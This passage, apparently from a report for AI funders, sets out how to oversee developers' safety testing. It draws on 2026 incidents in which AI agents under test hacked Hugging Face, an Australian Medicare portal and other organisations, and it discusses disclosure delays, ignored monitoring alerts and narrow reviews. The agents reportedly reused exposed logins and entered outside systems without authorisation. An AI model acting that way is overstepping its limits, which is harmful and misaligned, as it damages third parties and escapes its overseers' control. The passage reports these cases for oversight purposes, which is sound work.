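According to its version log, Anthropic (2026) made three further revisions by 26 May, for a total of four versions in 91 days. In version 3.1, it clarified that it remains free to pause, which creates no obligation. Version 3.2 was an improvement because it lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers. The log links to a marked-up comparison for each of these revisions, but not for version 3.0, where readers needed one most.

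A funder should check the rules as well as compliance with them, as an earlier change shows. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had completed some evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. That may have improved the tests, but it also made the deadline much easier to meet.

The policy was voluntary, so investors who had relied on the pledge had no obvious remedy unless their own contracts included it. Some may have welcomed the change, since a pause would have delayed the revenue they expected from their investment.

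### How long the news took in 2026

In 2026 several developers found that models under test had entered real organisations' systems, and the table compares four cases. The Hugging Face dates come from OpenAI's technical report and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers the company's own case, and The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* covers Google's. The Medicare dates are in Australian time and come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which summarises government documents, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

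| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When those affected knew | When the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19 July; made the link to Hugging Face on 20 July | By 16 July, through Hugging Face's own detection; OpenAI came forward on 20 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July |
| OpenAI agent and Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | By 12 August | OpenAI emailed on 10 September; staff saw the email on 11 September | 24 September |
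| Anthropic models and three organisations | From April | 24 July | 27 July, for the two that Anthropic could reach | 30 July |
| Google's Gemini and three companies | May | Late July at the latest | Google gave no date | 18 September |

The next table converts these dates into delays. It also shows how much earlier than the public a funder would have learned of each incident if the developer had sent notice exactly 72 hours after discovering it. The ranges are wide where a company gave only the month, and "late July" means 21 to 31 July.

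| Incident | Before the developer knew | From then until it told those affected | From the incident until the public knew | Funder's head start with 72-hour notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 8 days | 1 day | 10 days | None |
| Medicare portal | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days | 97 days | 40 days |
| Anthropic's earliest case | 85 to 114 days | 3 days | 91 to 120 days | 3 days |
| Google | Up to 91 days | Unknown | 110 to 140 days | At least 46 days |

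A notice clause would have helped most in the Medicare and Google cases, where the developers knew for weeks before the public did. It would have added almost nothing in the Hugging Face and Anthropic cases. It also could not have shortened the time each developer took to notice the problem, which was the longest delay in the Hugging Face, Medicare and Anthropic cases.

Hugging Face had already announced the attack when OpenAI discovered its own part in it. Willison notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 16 July to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI. Four days later, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some exposed login details, learned that it had already done so, and realised that both companies were investigating the same attack.

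OpenAI had earlier warnings. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. After a second alert, on 5 July, OpenAI found a serious breach of its internal software and took the affected system offline. It resumed hacking tests on 7 July, four days before the attack on Hugging Face began. OpenAI now accepts that it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals. If the 72 hours had started with the first alert, a funder would have had notice by 30 June, eleven days before the attack. But OpenAI's responders had not thought that alert serious enough to stop the test, and a funder's finance team would probably have made the same mistake.

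Whether a developer must send a notice depends on how the contract defines an incident. Google said it did not need to announce its case publicly because its safety checks had worked as intended, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). If a contract defined an incident as a failure of safeguards, Google could have given the same reason for not sending a notice. A better definition would cover any unauthorised access to a system outside the developer.

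Under a 72-hour notice clause, OpenAI's funders would have heard about the Medicare breach by 15 August, 26 days before OpenAI emailed the Australian government. Knowing about a breach before the victim would put a funder in an awkward position, so the clause should also require the developer to tell those affected first. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected. He now thinks it is better to share partial information, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports.

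OpenAI sent that email to an inbox for security tips from the public, and the prime minister's office did not learn of the breach until 19 September. The affected agency's security chief planned to ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything without mutual consent. A victim may thus want to keep a breach quiet as much as the developer does, which is another reason not to rely on the news.

OpenAI has since reported another hack more quickly. It told the government of New South Wales within 48 hours, and Kwon attributed the speed to live monitoring of models in training, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

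Incidents like these are also very hard to find by sampling. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found unauthorised access in six. A funder's reviewer who read 1,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 4 per cent chance of seeing any of the six. A better approach is to ask the developer to search every run for a specific sign, such as a connection to the internet, and report how many matches it found. Such searches can be expensive when there are many records. OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day on computing for a review of about 50 petabytes of data.

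### What to check, and when

The routine below is for a funder with some right to ask questions. A public shareholder can do the parts that rely on published documents.

| When | What to do | What should prompt escalation |
|---|---|---|
| Each model release | Compare the new system card with the last one, test by test | A test disappears without an explanation |
| Each model release | Ask which version the testers examined and what changed afterwards | The developer cannot identify the version |
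| Each model release, then monthly | Run the same private set of test questions, if the terms of service allow it | Results shift although the developer has announced no change |
| Each quarter | Compare the safety framework with the saved copy, including footnotes | A threshold moves shortly before the release of a model that might have crossed it |
| Each quarter | Ask who is in charge of testing and how many testers have left | The head of testing leaves without a successor, or several testers leave together |
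| Each quarter | Ask how many alerts the developer's monitoring raised and how many stopped work | The developer does not keep count |
| Each quarter | Search public incident registers and the news | An incident appears that the developer did not report |
| Within 3 days of an incident | Get the four dates in the incident table | The developer will not say when it first knew |
| 30 days after an incident | Ask for the cause and the scope of any outside review | The review leaves out the earliest warning |
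| 90 days after an incident | Ask for proof of the repair and an updated count of those affected | The same fault happens again |

A funder that repeats its own tests every month should expect false alarms. If it treats any change that would arise by chance less than 5 per cent of the time as a warning, it has a 46 per cent chance of at least one false warning in a year of testing an unchanged model (1 − 0.95¹²). With a 1 per cent cut-off, that falls to 11 per cent, but the funder will miss more small changes. It can reduce false alarms by repeating any surprising test before contacting the developer.

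The funder should also follow up on promises the developer made after earlier incidents. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI promised after the Hugging Face attack that staff would be alerted within 30 minutes of a problem and that work would pause automatically if the problem wasn't resolved. The funder can ask what share of alerts met the 30-minute limit. If no work has paused all year, the funder can ask OpenAI to demonstrate the automatic pause in a drill.

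Kwon also told the inquiry that the share of OpenAI's computing power used to improve alignment had risen to a "low double-digit percentage". This is a share of all its computing, so it is not comparable with Anthropic's figure of about 6 per cent, which covers only research computing.

Incident registers are an easy cross-check. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) keeps one, and its entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) covers the breaches of three organisations. AI software wrote the entry's summary, so a funder should look up the original source before acting on an entry.

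It is worth asking departing testers whether they will speak to the funder, though a single departure proves little because people leave companies for many reasons. ETV Bharat reports that Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident after a researcher had resigned over safety concerns, but the report does not show that the resignation caused the disclosure.

### What a funder can do about a bad answer

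The easiest response is to question the developer privately, but it may say that it is still investigating. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave journalists that answer two days after the company disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) shows that people in the industry were also pressing for answers. OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, 36 days after its first statement. Before then, a funder could have asked for the dates of the first alerts, which OpenAI's staff had probably already recorded.

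A funder should also ask again after a reassuring first answer. On 28 July OpenAI (2026) said it had found "a small number of cases" in which models had used exposed login details on other services. By October it had told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. The October figure covers a wider range of incidents, so the two statements do not conflict. But a funder who stopped asking in July would have badly underestimated the problem.

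The funder can demand an outside review, though a narrow one may miss the cause. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The alerts of 27 June and 5 July fell outside that period, so the reviewers were not asked why OpenAI had continued testing. A funder should insist that the review start with the earliest known warning. Even a thorough review does not oblige a company to fix anything. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, quotes Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who wants mandatory repairs and a way to tell outsiders about failed safety checks.

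An investor can withhold an instalment only if it still owes one and the contract makes payment depend on safety testing. Amazon had paid all of its $50 billion to OpenAI by early August, so it had no instalment left to withhold when OpenAI's security team documented the Medicare breach.

A cloud partner can stop hosting a model, but the model that caused the problem may not be on sale. OpenAI attributes most of the Hugging Face attack to a research prototype that it never intended to release, and the agent that entered the Medicare portal was also internal. Suspending OpenAI's public models would have hurt customers without stopping either system. To stop them, the partner would have had to cut off the computing that OpenAI uses for research, which could cause a much larger dispute and cost the partner far more revenue.

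Shareholders of a listed company can propose a resolution asking for an independent audit or a report on testing. Most such resolutions are advisory, so the board can ignore one even if it wins a majority. The SEC rule in force in 2025 required the proposer to have held at least $25,000 of shares for a year, or a smaller amount for longer. If that rule still applies, someone who first bought Anthropic shares in its November 2026 offering could not propose a resolution until November 2027.

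In 2024, two shareholder proposals about AI attracted considerable support without passing. The AFL-CIO, a federation of American trade unions, asked Apple to report on its use of AI and any ethical guidelines it had adopted. Norway's sovereign wealth fund and the British fund manager Legal & General backed the proposal, which received 37.5 per cent of the vote. A similar proposal at Netflix received about 43 per cent. Both were about how a company uses AI, so support for a resolution on dangerous-capability tests might be quite different.

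Anthropic's founders have about 61 per cent of the votes, so shareholders should measure support among everybody else. If a resolution won 20 per cent of all votes with the founders opposed, about half of the other votes (20 ÷ 39) would have been in favour, which a board might find hard to dismiss.

The last resort is to sell the shares. A small holder's sale doesn't noticeably affect the developer, which keeps the money it has already raised, and the buyer may care less about testing. Owners of private shares often need the company's consent to sell. Insider-trading law may also delay a sale by a funder that learned of the problem in confidence.

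### What funders and markets have done so far

Large funders can put pressure on an AI developer very quickly, at least when they fear losing the people who make their investment valuable. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft offered to hire him and any colleagues who followed, other investors pressed for his return, and he was back within five days. The dispute had little to do with testing, though, and funders might worry much less about a safety problem found in a test log.

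Market prices are weak evidence of how investors judged the incidents of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic were both private when they disclosed the breaches in the table, so neither had a listed share price that could fall. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* notes that retail sentiment towards OpenAI on the investor forum Stocktwits was "bearish" that day. The page gives no earlier reading, and forum users' opinions are a poor guide to what large funders think. Alphabet was listed, but so many other things affect its share price that the effect of Google's case would be hard to isolate.

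Now that Anthropic is listed, investors can watch how its share price moves after its next incident, but one day's trading will seldom show whether the incident caused the move unless the fall is very large. Suppose the shares normally move by about 3 per cent a day, and news of a testing failure lowers the price by 1 per cent on average. An analyst would need about 35 such incidents to distinguish that effect from ordinary movements with 95 per cent confidence ((1.96 × 3 ÷ 1)² ≈ 35).

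### When everyone leaves the checking to someone else

This checking takes time and money, and every funder benefits if one of them does it. Suppose that monitoring a developer costs $3 million a year and prevents expected losses of $60 million, which funders would otherwise bear in proportion to their stakes. A funder with 2 per cent would save $1.2 million, so it will not pay the $3 million alone. If 50 funders each own 2 per cent, none monitors the developer, although monitoring would prevent losses twenty times its cost. This is consistent with Calvello's observation in Institutional Investor that few asset owners ask about AI safety.

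Any funder with more than 5 per cent would gain enough from the monitoring to cover its full cost. The economists Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny similarly argued in *Large Shareholders and Corporate Control* (1986) that a large shareholder may monitor managers for its own benefit, and that smaller shareholders gain without paying.

Several large funders can still leave the job to each other. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann analysed this problem in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985). Let *b* be what each funder gains if anybody checks, *c* the cost to the one that does, and *N* the number of funders. If they decide independently and each is equally likely to check, then in equilibrium the chance that nobody does is:

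(*c*/*b*)^(*N*/(*N* − 1))

If checking costs half of what each funder would gain from it, the chance that nobody checks is 25 per cent with two funders, 46 per cent with ten and 49 per cent with 40. Adding large funders therefore makes it less likely that anyone checks, unless they agree who is responsible.

The simplest agreement is to have one lead investor do the checking and the others reimburse it. This works best if the lead has no other business with the developer. Anthropic's largest outside shareholders also sell it computing power, so they could lose money by reporting a problem. A lead investor might also check carefully but keep quiet to protect its chances of joining the next funding round.

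A shared monitor avoids some of these conflicts. If funders split the $3 million in proportion to their stakes, one with 2 per cent would pay $60,000 for a benefit of $1.2 million. Few would choose to pay even that if they could get the benefit for free, so the financing contract should require that the fee come out of the money raised, before any investor can opt out. The funders, not the developer, should choose the monitor.

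Bond markets have long used a trustee to act for all the holders of a bond, and US law requires one for most large public issues. But before a default, the trustee generally has only the duties listed in the contract, which are usually few. A safety monitor with a similarly short list would do very little, so its contract should set out the whole checking routine, with dates. Bond contracts also commonly let holders of 25 per cent of the debt demand early repayment after a default. Funders could use the same threshold to let a minority order an outside review, so that a large investor with business to protect could not block it.

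If shareholders of a listed developer agree to act together and jointly own more than 5 per cent of a class of its voting shares, US law may require them to disclose themselves as a group. Securities law would also limit what the monitor could tell its clients privately. If the monitor published its findings instead, investors who had not helped pay its fee would benefit too.
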